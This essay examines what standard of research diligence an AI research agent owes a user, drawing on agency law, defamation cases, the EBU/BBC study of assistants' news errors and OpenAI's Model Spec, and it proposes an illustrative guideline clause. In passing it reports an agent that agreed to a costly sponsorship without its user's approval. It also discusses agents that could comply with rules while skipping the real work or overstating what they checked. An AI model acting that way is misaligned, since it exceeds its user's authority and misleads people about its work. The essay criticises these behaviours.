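Suppose two bloggers each looked up the city's rule, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore 4 in 68, or about 6%. But if the second blogger copied the first, they will always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 20%.

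Two bloggers can also share a mistake without copying each other. If both read the city's page last year, before the rule changed, they are now wrong even though each did their own research. So the agent needs to find out where each blogger got the information, and when.

AI agents are prone to this mistake because they tend to favour points that many passages repeat. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists graded AI assistants' answers, includes a possible example. ChatGPT said that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American trade measures a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who graded the answer thought the error probably came from such reports. Checking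 more outlets might only have made ChatGPT more confident, whereas a transcript would have shown what Trudeau said.

An agent can't always trace a claim to its origin. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated a claim about his appeal to extremists and attributed it to a Wikipedia page. That page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. An agent that can't trace a claim any further should say so and name the last source it could read.

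The tenant's agent doesn't always need two sources. The ordinance is the city's rule, so ten lawyers' blogs that agree with it add very little. A second source would be more useful for learning what isn't in the ordinance, such as whether the city actually fines people who break it.

### How courts judge a journalist's checking

A newspaper can check a story carefully and still publish something false that damages a person's reputation. In *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered when the law should protect a newspaper that does this. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued over a *Sunday Times* article that accused him of misleading the Irish parliament. The court held that a newspaper could have a defence if the public interest justified publication and the newspaper had met the standard of responsible journalism.

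Lord Nicholls listed ten matters for courts to consider:

1. how serious the allegation is
2. what the information is about, and how far it concerns the public
3. who the source is, including whether the source has direct knowledge or a grudge
4. what the journalist did to verify the information
5. the status of the information, such as whether a respected investigation has already looked into it
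6. how urgent the matter is
7. whether the journalist asked the person accused for comment
8. whether the article gave the gist of that person's side
9. the tone of the article, since a newspaper can raise questions without presenting an allegation as fact
10. the circumstances of publication, including the timing

Nicholls meant the list as an illustration, and the weight of each item depends on the case. Several items, including seriousness and urgency, would also matter to the tenant's agent. He also warned courts against hindsight, as Murphy did when writing about lawyers.

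The court denied the *Sunday Times* the defence. Reynolds had given parliament his own explanation, and the newspaper's British edition left it out because the journalist didn't believe it. Nicholls accepted that a journalist may reject an explanation, but not that this justified leaving it out of an article that made serious charges. A research agent could make the same mistake by leaving out the subletting ban in the tenant's lease because it thinks a court would refuse to enforce it. It might be right about the court, but it would still have to tell her about the ban.

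The UK Supreme Court (2012) later considered how much verification responsible journalism required in *Flood v Times*. *The Times* had reported corruption allegations against a police officer. The court unanimously held that the responsible journalism defence protected the article, reversing the Court of Appeal.

Section 4 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 replaced the *Reynolds* defence. A publisher must now show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A publisher who did no checking will usually find it hard to show that this belief was reasonable.

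American law requires much less of people who criticise public officials. In the US Supreme Court case *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate for office had read out a union member's accusations in a televised speech, including the false claim that money had passed between a union president and Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff. Thompson won $5,000 in damages at trial. But as a public official, he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

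Louisiana's highest court thought St. Amant had been reckless because he had no personal knowledge of Thompson's activities, relied on one man's sworn statement and didn't check it with others at the union office. The US Supreme Court disagreed because nothing showed that St. Amant had seriously doubted the accusation. Justice White wrote that "failure to investigate does not in itself establish bad faith."

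White acknowledged the complaint that this rule puts "a premium on ignorance". The court accepted that drawback because it feared a stricter rule would make people censor themselves when discussing officials. That concern doesn't apply to the tenant's agent, because requiring it to open the city's page wouldn't silence anyone. Under the American rule, an agent could avoid blame by reading so little that it never had doubts.

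Even under this rule, White wrote, claiming good faith was unlikely to help someone who relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call or made wildly improbable allegations. A jury could also find recklessness when there were obvious reasons to doubt an informant. This is a sensible minimum for a research agent, whatever else it owes. Suppose the tenant's agent sees in a search result that the city changed its rule three months ago, but repeats the older blog anyway. That is worse than never having looked, and it would be visible in the research log.

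Justice Fortas, who dissented, would have required St. Amant to check the accusation. If St. Amant had checked in good faith, Fortas would have protected him even though the accusation was false. The dissent is much closer than the majority opinion to what a tenant would want from someone researching for her.

### What journalists found when they graded AI assistants

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. They collected answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

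271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged whether each answer was accurate on the day it was given, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They counted a problem as significant if it would materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader.

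The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
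|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's high total came mostly from its sourcing. On accuracy, the four assistants were almost level, at 18–22%.

Some of the errors misstated the law, which would have worried the tenant. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini said that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when it would ban selling and supplying them. Out-of-date information was another frequent problem. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death.

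The 45% figure doesn't measure how often research agents fail today, because it comes from free chatbots answering short questions in mid-2025. Asking the chatbots to favour one broadcaster may also have encouraged some of the sourcing errors. The graders worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, although hiding the chatbots' names should at least have kept the comparison between chatbots fair.

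The assistants may already have been improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Those figures are based on 362 and 237 answers respectively, and some product versions changed between the rounds.

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

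*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published that day, in six languages. Software scored the answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with the EBU's. Four of the six got more than 90% right. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average.

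More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. This suggests that the correspondent addresses the most common cause of error when she tells her assistant to go back to someone with direct knowledge. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, at 79%, and when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English sources often reported different details. The tenant's agent could have even more trouble finding the right page, since a city's website may be harder to search than the BBC's.

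The chatbots also struggled when a question contained a subtle mistake. Models that got 88–96% of ordinary questions right got only 19–70% of these right. A tenant could easily make such a mistake by asking, "Since the city allows short stays, how do I register?" If the city doesn't allow them, an agent that only answers her question will explain how to register without correcting her.

Chatbots did better in a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. The testers put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, as described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In one question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports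 that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots can probably catch well-known propaganda more easily than a small factual slip, because journalists may already have published a correction that the chatbot can find.

### What changes when there is one reader

A newspaper that can't confirm a story can leave it out, and its readers are usually no worse off. But the tenant has to decide on Friday even if her agent can't confirm the answer. If the agent refuses to answer because the city office hasn't replied, she may sign the lease based on a blog she found herself. The agent should therefore give her a provisional answer and explain what could change it.

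According to the SPJ code, neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy. That applies to provisional answers too, because an agent can be quick and accurate if it doesn't overstate what it knows. "A two-year-old blog says yes, but I haven't checked the city's page" is true even if the blog is wrong. The assistants in the EBU study rarely showed such restraint, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

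Naming a source is no substitute for a quick check, though. St. Amant wrongly thought he had no responsibility for the accusations because he was only quoting someone, and an agent that attributes its answer to a blog could make the same excuse. The link gives the tenant a way to check, but she may well not use it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The agent should therefore open the city's page first and attribute whatever it still can't confirm to its source.

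Journalists can also spread the cost of checking over many readers. If a reporter spends $50 worth of time confirming a rule for 10,000 readers, the check costs half a cent per reader. The tenant would have to pay the full $50 for the same work, which is a good reason not to expect her agent to do everything a newspaper would. However, thousands of tenants in one city may ask the same provider's agent about the same rule. The provider could confirm the rule once and reuse the answer, as long as it recorded the date and rechecked for changes. It would then have to be as careful as a publisher, because one mistake would reach every tenant who asked.

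The duty to seek a reply matters most when the research is about a person. The applicant whom the landlord's agent mistook for an evicted namesake could quickly correct the mistake if asked. The agent usually shouldn't contact her without the landlord's permission, but it can search for any explanation she has already published, include it in the report, and advise the landlord to ask her before turning her down. For the tenant's question, her landlord could say whether he would waive the subletting ban, but the decision to ask him is hers, since she may not want him to know her plans before she signs.

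Corrections are harder for an agent than for a newspaper, which can print them where its readers will see them. The EBU and BBC note that news organisations also make mistakes but have ways to find, admit and correct them, and both want AI assistants held to the same accountability. If the tenant returns on Thursday and the agent notices that Wednesday's answer was wrong, it should say so at the top of its reply rather than just give a different answer, because she may already have acted on the first one. If she doesn't return, only the provider can reach her. If the provider discovers that its agent has been misreading the dates on city websites, it could find the affected reports in its logs and warn the people who received them, ideally reaching the tenant before Friday.

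## Which standard fits an AI delegate

A provider deciding how its AI agent should research a question can borrow from the standards for agents in the legal sense, other fiduciaries, professional researchers and journalists. Legal agents are fiduciaries too, but they have their own column because agency law has more detailed rules about instructions.

| | Legal agent | Other fiduciary | Professional researcher | Journalist |
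|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owes the duty to | The principal | The client or beneficiary | The client or employer, and often a court, investors or readers | The public, and in part the people in the story |
| Trigger | Agreeing to act for someone and under their control | Holding a position such as trustee, or inviting trust | Taking on the work | Publishing |
| What sets the level | The care normal among similar agents, plus any special skill | Strict loyalty, with ordinary prudence | The profession's rules | Codes of ethics, the seriousness of the claim and the time available |
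| When work may stop | After normal diligence, or when the principal says so | When a prudent person would stop | At an informed judgment, a finished protocol or enough evidence | When the claim stands up, or the story says who is making it |
| What the person must disclose | Material facts, including their own failures | Conflicts of interest and unusual transactions | Methods, gaps or doubts, depending on the profession | Sources, doubts and corrections |
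| Who enforces it | The principal, by dismissal or in court | The beneficiary, in court | Courts, regulators, journals and employers | Editors and readers, and courts in defamation cases |

One person can owe duties from several columns at once, because the first two columns mostly describe a relationship and the last two a way of working. A lawyer, for example, is her client's agent and fiduciary, and she also follows her profession's rules on citing cases. But the duties in all four columns are meant for people, and an AI delegate differs from a person in ways that affect what it should owe.

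### How an AI delegate differs from a human one

A human assistant who receives a 60-page lease an hour before the signing may reasonably skim it, but an AI agent can read every page in that time. This speed raises the standard of diligence the agent owes for anything it can open by itself.

Some checks take the agent little effort but take up other people's time, though. A clerk at the city office might need five minutes to answer an email. If a provider's agents sent 5,000 a week, answering them would take the clerks more than 400 hours. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the general point that AI agents with superhuman speed and scale could obey laws designed for people and still do harm. So the agent shouldn't contact the office for every user merely because emails are easy for it to send.

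A provider's agent can also repeat one mistake across millions of users. Suppose it sometimes misreads the date on which a city's rule takes effect, and this costs one tenant in a thousand $12,000. The expected loss is only $12 per tenant, so no tenant would pay the $60,000 needed to fix the fault. But if 10,000 tenants use the agent, the expected losses total $120,000, and the provider should pay for the repair. Repetition therefore raises the provider's duty to test and correct the agent much more than it raises the agent's duty in any single search. Lange cautions that to find patterns no user could notice, a provider has to watch its users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

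The agent has no licence or money to lose. Designing it to value its own money could create a conflict of interest with its user, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Someone else must therefore face the consequences, but that is no reason to expect less care from the agent. If anything, the agent should disclose more about its work, because the tenant can't rely on its fear of losing a licence.

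It also matters that the standard names a responsible company, because people may otherwise blame the wrong party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself, and about 36% of them assigned some to the AI. When they learned that an AI can't legally bear fault, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the stories was about a research report, but the tenant is both user and victim, so people could easily blame her.

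Many research agents can't telephone anyone, visit the flat or look through paper files at city hall. A human assistant could ring the city office and might have an answer in ten minutes. An agent can't owe a call it is unable to make, so it has a lower duty to check than an assistant or an agent that can make calls. However, it should give the tenant the office's number and the exact question to ask, since she may otherwise assume it did everything an assistant would have done.

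Finally, unlike a human assistant, an AI delegate gets its work habits largely from its provider. If the provider allows five searches and the agent uses them all before it opens the ordinance, the provider's limit caused the shortfall. The tenant needs the same care either way, so this difference affects who owes the care rather than how much. *Governing AI Agents* proposes dividing liability by who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it, and in the tenant's case the provider meets both tests.

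### How high to set the level

The simplest proposal is to hold an AI agent to the standard of a competent human assistant. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The comparison is also useful because there is no profession of AI researchers to set a standard, but most people can judge whether an assistant should have opened the lease. It is a good minimum but too forgiving as a complete standard, since it would excuse an agent for skipping work that a human wouldn't have had time to do, even when the agent did have time.

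Perhaps the agent should instead act as the relevant professional would. The tenant's question is partly legal, and special skill raises the care that a human agent owes. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies a similar rule from negligence law to AI developers, holding them to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. Erickson also wants the care that conversational agents owe to match their capabilities and their access to private information.

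But this proposal could discourage good products. *Governing AI Agents* notes that the Restatement's rule on special skill seems to require more from an agent built for one field than from a general agent working in that field. A large provider might then avoid building a legal agent, leaving the market to smaller companies with less reliable ones. Judging the agent by the task it accepts would reduce that incentive. A general assistant that agrees to interpret a lease would owe the same care as a product sold for reading leases, so its provider could not lower the standard by calling it general.

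In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that a human benchmark is too low because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Diamantis would call an AI negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all people and AIs doing the same kind of work. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, this would keep negligence law's focus on fault but change the comparison group.

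Suppose people read 1,000 leases for tenants and miss a subletting ban in 60 of them, while AI agents read 9,000 and miss one in 180. If each miss counts as an injury, the combined rate is 240 in 10,000, or 2.4%. If that rate sets the standard, a new agent that missed 3% would be negligent, although people miss 6%. As AI agents improve and do more of the work, the combined rate falls and the standard becomes stricter.

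Diamantis's test compares each agent with an average, which can be too low, just as industry custom was in Hand's case about the tugs without working radios. If every provider's agent skips the lease, they all pass. The test also judges an agent by its results over thousands of cases, so someone must count the injuries before applying it. That could help a regulator compare products, but it doesn't help the tenant's agent decide, while it is still researching, whether to open another page.

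Others might prefer to let the agent do less and disclose everything it skipped. This respects the tenant's choice if she wants a quick answer, and Yao's account of liability gives it some support. If a legal research tool presents invented cases as real and hides its uncertainty, Yao would consider holding the developer liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly supplying false information to guide someone else. If the tool labels the cases as unverified and the lawyer files them anyway, the lawyer bears most of the responsibility.

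But a tenant, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to check, and disclosing a skipped check can be much less efficient than making it. If the agent writes "I have not opened your lease", she may spend half an hour reading it herself. If her time is worth $40 an hour, that costs her $20, when the agent could have read the lease for a few cents. Ayres and Balkin also point out that in product liability a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. Disclosure should replace a check only when the agent can't make the check at reasonable cost or the user has chosen to go without it.

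The remaining proposal puts the whole duty on the provider, as the maker of a product. Ayres and Balkin take this view of defamation. They compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the law expects people to research a topic before publishing, while a language model generates text on request. That description fit the language models of 2024 better than it fits an agent that searches, opens sources and compares them. But their main point still holds, since only the people and companies behind an agent can bear its legal responsibilities.

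A product standard also suits faults that affect many users at once. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which Cheong and colleagues describe in their paper on AI delegation, makes producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness and lets courts presume some facts when the producer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for general-purpose models because it is more flexible and gives more weight to the benefits that risky activities bring to others.

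Under either approach, somebody has to describe what a well-designed agent would do, which in the tenant's case is to open the lease. A product standard can therefore determine who pays when the agent doesn't, but identifying the failure requires a conduct standard.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao's *Reasonable Agent Standard* comes closest to such a description for AI agents in general. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together. Two people painting a house, for example, have to fit their plans together, respond to each other and know what the other is doing. Yao doesn't think AI systems truly share plans with people, but users often treat them as if they did. A developer would therefore meet the standard by building four safeguards into its agent:

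1. Before a high-risk act, the agent describes what it is about to do and gets the user's approval. High-risk acts include those that can't be undone, affect other people, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
2. When someone might rely on a recommendation for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During a long task, the agent checks periodically that its work still follows the user's goal.
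4. The company that controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals, so that any later change to them would show.

One of Yao's examples, from a *New York Times* report, shows why the first safeguard matters. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which an approval step would have let him refuse.

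A court can look for these features in the agent's code, interface and logs without deciding whether each answer was reasonable. Yao would also count missing or selective logs against the company responsible for them. That rule is useful because providers facing liability may discard their logs, a risk raised in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on why AI systems don't fit agency law.

However, the standard covers how a company designed its system and gives little guidance on how much research is enough. Suppose the tenant's agent reads only the blog, labels its answer "moderately confident", links to the blog and logs its single search. It has taken no high-risk action and stuck to her question about short-stay letting. It could satisfy all four requirements without opening the city's page. Yao mentions verifying sources before making factual claims, but only as one possible way to meet the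 third requirement.

Yao also acknowledges that the standard needs testing. Users might get used to approving requests without reading them, or be confused by so many signs of uncertainty. One clear sentence about the unread lease would probably help the tenant more than a confidence score beside every paragraph.

### A combined standard

The four human standards can fill the gap if each governs the part of the work it suits best.

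Ideas from agency law can describe the relationship between an AI agent and its user, whether or not the law itself applies. The agent serves the user's purpose, follows her instructions and reports what she would want to know.

Loyalty should govern the choice of sources. An agent may use the short-stay site's guide for hosts if it is the best source on how the site works, but not because the site pays the agent's provider.

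An agent should apply journalistic checks to important claims, meaning those that would change what the user does if they were wrong. For these, it needs the original source or independent confirmation. One decent source is enough for a claim made in passing, such as that a city has 400 registered short lets.

An AI agent should use professional methods when the stakes justify the extra work or the user asks for them. A landlord buying a building might reasonably want a search for every court decision on the city's rule. For the tenant, the agent can use a single professional method, such as a second reading of her lease, without the rest of the profession's procedures.

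The agent should do at least what a competent human assistant with the same access would do, and more whenever an extra check is worthwhile. If it lacks access that a human assistant would have, it should tell the user which check it could not do. Yao's safeguards can support this standard, because the logs record whether the agent opened the sources and the approval step stops it from emailing the landlord without permission.

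### Three requests

For the tenant's question, the combined standard follows agency law in having the agent read the lease, because she wants to let this particular flat. The agent also reads the ordinance itself, as a journalist would to check an important claim, and reads the lease a second time, a method taken from professional practice. If the lease permits subletting and the ordinance is clear, the agent can stop there and tell her that the city office hasn't confirmed the rule.

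Now suppose she asks which year a song came out, because she and a friend disagree. Nothing depends on the answer, so one page from a reliable music reference is enough, and she doesn't need a paragraph about how the agent found it. A full professional search would waste her time even if it cost the provider nothing. Even then, the agent can't cite a page it hasn't opened, and it shouldn't steer her towards a paid subscription because the provider earns a commission.

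A medical question requires much more diligence. Suppose a man with back pain asks whether he can take an over-the-counter painkiller with his prescription medicine. The agent first needs to know the names of both, what other medicines he takes and any relevant conditions, since a general answer could be wrong for him. It then reads the official safety information for each product and compares it with an independent medical reference. It doesn't need to conduct a systematic review, but it can look for a published one.

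If the sources disagree or don't cover his situation, the agent should advise him not to combine the two until he has spoken to a pharmacist, because a night of back pain is usually better than a dangerous reaction. He may be able to call a late-night pharmacy even though the agent can't. But if he says he has already taken both and feels faint, the agent should tell him to call emergency services immediately, because another ten minutes of research could hurt him.

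### Whether the standard is too vague

The most serious objection to combining four standards is that it gives a critic four ways to find fault. Suppose the tenant's agent reads the lease and the ordinance but misses a recent court decision. One reviewer might say that no ordinary assistant would have searched for court decisions, while another says that a lawyer would have. The provider couldn't know beforehand which reviewer would prevail, and the tenant couldn't predict how much research the agent would do.

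Part of this problem arises with any standard of reasonable care. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a grocery store that must clean up a spill within a reasonable time. How long stores usually take doesn't determine how long they should take, which requires a judgment about what is appropriate. People tolerate this uncertainty, but they have far more experience with grocery stores than with AI agents.

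Ranking the duties would make the combined standard more predictable. The user's instructions can limit how much work the agent does, but they can't authorise it to mislead her about that work. Loyalty applies to every request, however small, while the journalistic and professional checks depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

Fixed rules, such as opening every cited page, can settle the clear cases. The critic is right that difficult cases remain, and that a provider writing its own rules may decide that any expensive check is unreasonable to require.

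Lange suggests a way to address the second problem. Fiduciary law requires only reasonable investigation, and Lange would have outsiders review a developer's claim that more monitoring is too expensive. These reviewers would have no commercial ties to the developer, and they could examine its costs and publish their findings. The same procedure could work for research, where a provider that says a second reading of every lease costs too much would have to show the reviewers its figures.

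Reviewers could still disagree about whether the tenant's agent should look for court decisions on a rule only three months old. The search might cost only a few cents, but it would probably find nothing, and each extra result takes time to read. If the agent skips the search, it can say so in one sentence, so the tenant can ask for it before Friday.

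## Writing the standard into model behaviour guidelines

A provider that settles on a standard of care still has to explain it to its staff, its users and its model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company uses its guidelines, the Model Spec. Staff train models towards the behaviour the Spec describes and test them against it. People outside the company can use it to tell whether an odd answer was a mistake or intended.

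Guidelines don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, and it accepts that its models fall short of it. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or miss situations that come up only in real use. A clause requiring agents to open the tenant's lease is therefore a target that the provider still has to train and test for.

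### Precise rules and open standards

A guideline can set a precise rule in advance or leave the decision to the model's judgment. If the rule is "Open every page you cite," a reviewer can quickly check the research log to see whether the agent followed it. An open standard such as "Check as the stakes require" leaves the agent to work out what it means for each request.

Precise rules fail when an agent can obey them and still miss their purpose. An agent asked about a lease can open a blog, cite it and never look at the lease, yet still follow the rule about citations. Adding rules doesn't necessarily help. If the provider requires three sources for every answer, the agent can comply by citing three blogs that copied one another, and it has to find two more sources even when an ordinance has already settled the question.

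Open standards are harder to apply consistently. Two runs of the same agent may treat the same lease differently, and the tenant can't predict how hers will be handled. An agent that stopped early can nearly always describe what it did as enough, and a reviewer who disagrees has no specific requirement to cite.

OpenAI has a small set of hard rules that users and operators can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. (*Operators*, which OpenAI calls developers, are businesses that build products on a provider's model.) For grey areas, it lists considerations to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". It also gives short examples of good and bad replies, often to hard requests where the two are difficult to tell apart.

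Even a very capable model may still need written guidance. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle trade-offs between values, and that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. One such trade-off is how much of the tenant's time a small reduction in risk is worth. Training can replace some instructions, though. OpenAI once told models to show their working on difficult calculations, and says they now learn to do so in training.

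Whether a research standard should be written as a rule depends on how much the right conduct varies between requests. A rule suits opening cited pages, because doing so is almost always right and costs cents. A rule setting the number of sources would not work, because one might be enough for the year a song came out, while a landlord buying a building might need dozens.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

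The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, summarised in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". This covers both thoroughness and efficiency but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

OpenAI has revised the document many times since, and reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and care includes following relevant professional norms and "doing work people can rely on". When an agent researches a legal question, those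 norms could include a lawyer's duty to check citations.

These values are too general to tell an agent whether to open a lease, so the detailed wording matters more. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by authority, is fundamentally unchanged.

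Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank next, followed by operators' instructions. Only an explicit instruction from a user or operator can override a user-level default. Context can also override guidelines, the weakest level. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear without further permission.

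Several passages in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October 2025, bear on the tenant's research.

| Passage | What it would mean for the tenant's agent | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the letter and spirit of instructions | Treat her question as one about this lease | Root |
| Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy | Keep to limits on time and cost, and tell her if they are too tight | Root |
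| Control and communicate side effects | Don't email the landlord or expose her private data | Root (user level since October 2026) |
| Do not lie | Be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, and give an audit trail on request | User |
| Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions | Look in the lease before asking her what it says | Guideline |
| Express uncertainty | Warn her more clearly because the stakes are high | Guideline |

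The firmest passages concern the user's purpose and limits. The agent must consider the tenant's underlying intent, which is to let this particular flat, but it must not overstep. In OpenAI's example, the model may advise a user having trouble with a peer but may not message the peer on its own. So the tenant's agent can suggest that she ask her landlord about the subletting ban, but it can't ask him for her.

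The *scope of autonomy* is a shared understanding of what the agent may do and spend. OpenAI suggests recording it with fields such as a latest time and a maximum cost. If the agent can't finish within the scope, or if a wider scope would substantially improve the result, it should tell the user and ask for approval. For a research agent, this is a duty to tell the user when a limit has kept it from completing the research.

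Side effects include sending emails and making web requests that contain sensitive data, so the agent shouldn't paste the tenant's name and address into a search. OpenAI also notes that generating text can use up the user's time and money, which is a reason to avoid forty-page reports.

The passages most relevant to how much a model should read are guidelines. Under one, the model should fill gaps from context or trusted sources, such as files and the web, before it questions the user, which favours opening the lease. Under the same guideline, the model should weigh the harm of a mistake, including wasted tokens and time, against the user's time and any delay from asking. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which providers measure a model's work.) This resembles Hand's formula, but OpenAI applies it to whether the model should ask a question or proceed on an assumption, not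 to whether it should open another page.

"Express uncertainty" calls for more caution where errors could have serious consequences, but most of what it describes is a matter of wording. An agent that had read only the blog could comply by hedging more heavily. OpenAI does add that the model should use reasoning and tools to improve its confidence "when appropriate". In one example, a model that gives Paraguay's population from memory breaks the guideline because its figure is probably out of date, while a model that searches first complies. The example shows when to search, but neither guideline says how much searching is enough. (A separate group of defaults, "Do the best work", sets basic standards of competence, including factual accuracy, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.)

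Because these are guidelines, context alone can override them. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic. That makes sense for tone, but if the tenant begins with "Quick question", a model might take the phrase as permission to skip reading the lease, when she probably only wanted a short answer.

### What the ranking of answers leaves out

"Express uncertainty" also ranks the possible results, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

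This ranking is an outcome standard. If the agent had read only the blog and the blog happened to be right, a confident yes would rank first. The ranking also doesn't show how much worse each result is than the one above it, which the agent needs to know to decide whether to keep working.

Suppose a confident right answer scores 10 points, a hedged right answer 8 and no answer 0. On a small question, a hedged wrong answer scores −10 and a confident wrong answer −30. On a serious question, they score −100 and −300. As in the earlier estimates, an answer has an 80% chance of being right if the agent has read only the blog, and 96% if it has also read the city's page. A confident answer to the small question from the blog alone scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.

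| Question | What the agent has read | Average score if confident | Average score if hedged | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Blog | 2.0 | 4.4 | Hedge |
| Small | City's page | 8.4 | 7.3 | Answer confidently |
| Serious | Blog | −52.0 | −13.6 | Don't answer yet |
| Serious | City's page | −2.4 | 3.7 | Hedge |

Both sets of scores follow OpenAI's order but lead to different choices on the same evidence. A model given only the order couldn't determine that the serious question calls for more reading before giving any answer.

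By default, OpenAI also wants models to express doubt in ordinary words and avoid percentages unless the user or operator asks for them. American intelligence analysts instead tie their words to numbers. The reason for the doubt is more useful to the tenant than either way of expressing it.

### A specimen clause

A clause on diligence should specify how the agent decides what to read as well as how it words its doubts. The illustrative clause below doesn't come from any provider's guidelines.

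> *Research with care (illustration)*
>
> 1. Match your checking to the harm a wrong answer could do and to how likely you are to be wrong. Consider what the user plans to do with the answer. Take another step if it is worth the money, delay and reading time.
> 2. Open every source you cite and read the part that supports your claim. Read any file the user has given you whose contents could defeat their purpose.
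> 3. If a claim would change what the user does, find the original source. If you can't, look for a second source that got the information independently.
> 4. Check how old each source is, and whether the facts could have changed since.
> 5. When sources conflict, find out why. If you can't, tell the user about the conflict and which source you trust more.
> 6. Stop when no further step is worth the money and time, when recent searches have found nothing useful, or when you reach a limit on time or money. Deliver the answer while the user can still act on it.
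> 7. Put the answer first. Then name any check you didn't make that could change what the user does. Never state or imply that you did work you didn't do.

Items 1, 3 and 6 mostly rely on the agent's judgment. Item 2 and the last sentence of item 7 are close to precise rules, because the right conduct hardly varies and a reviewer can find a breach in a log.

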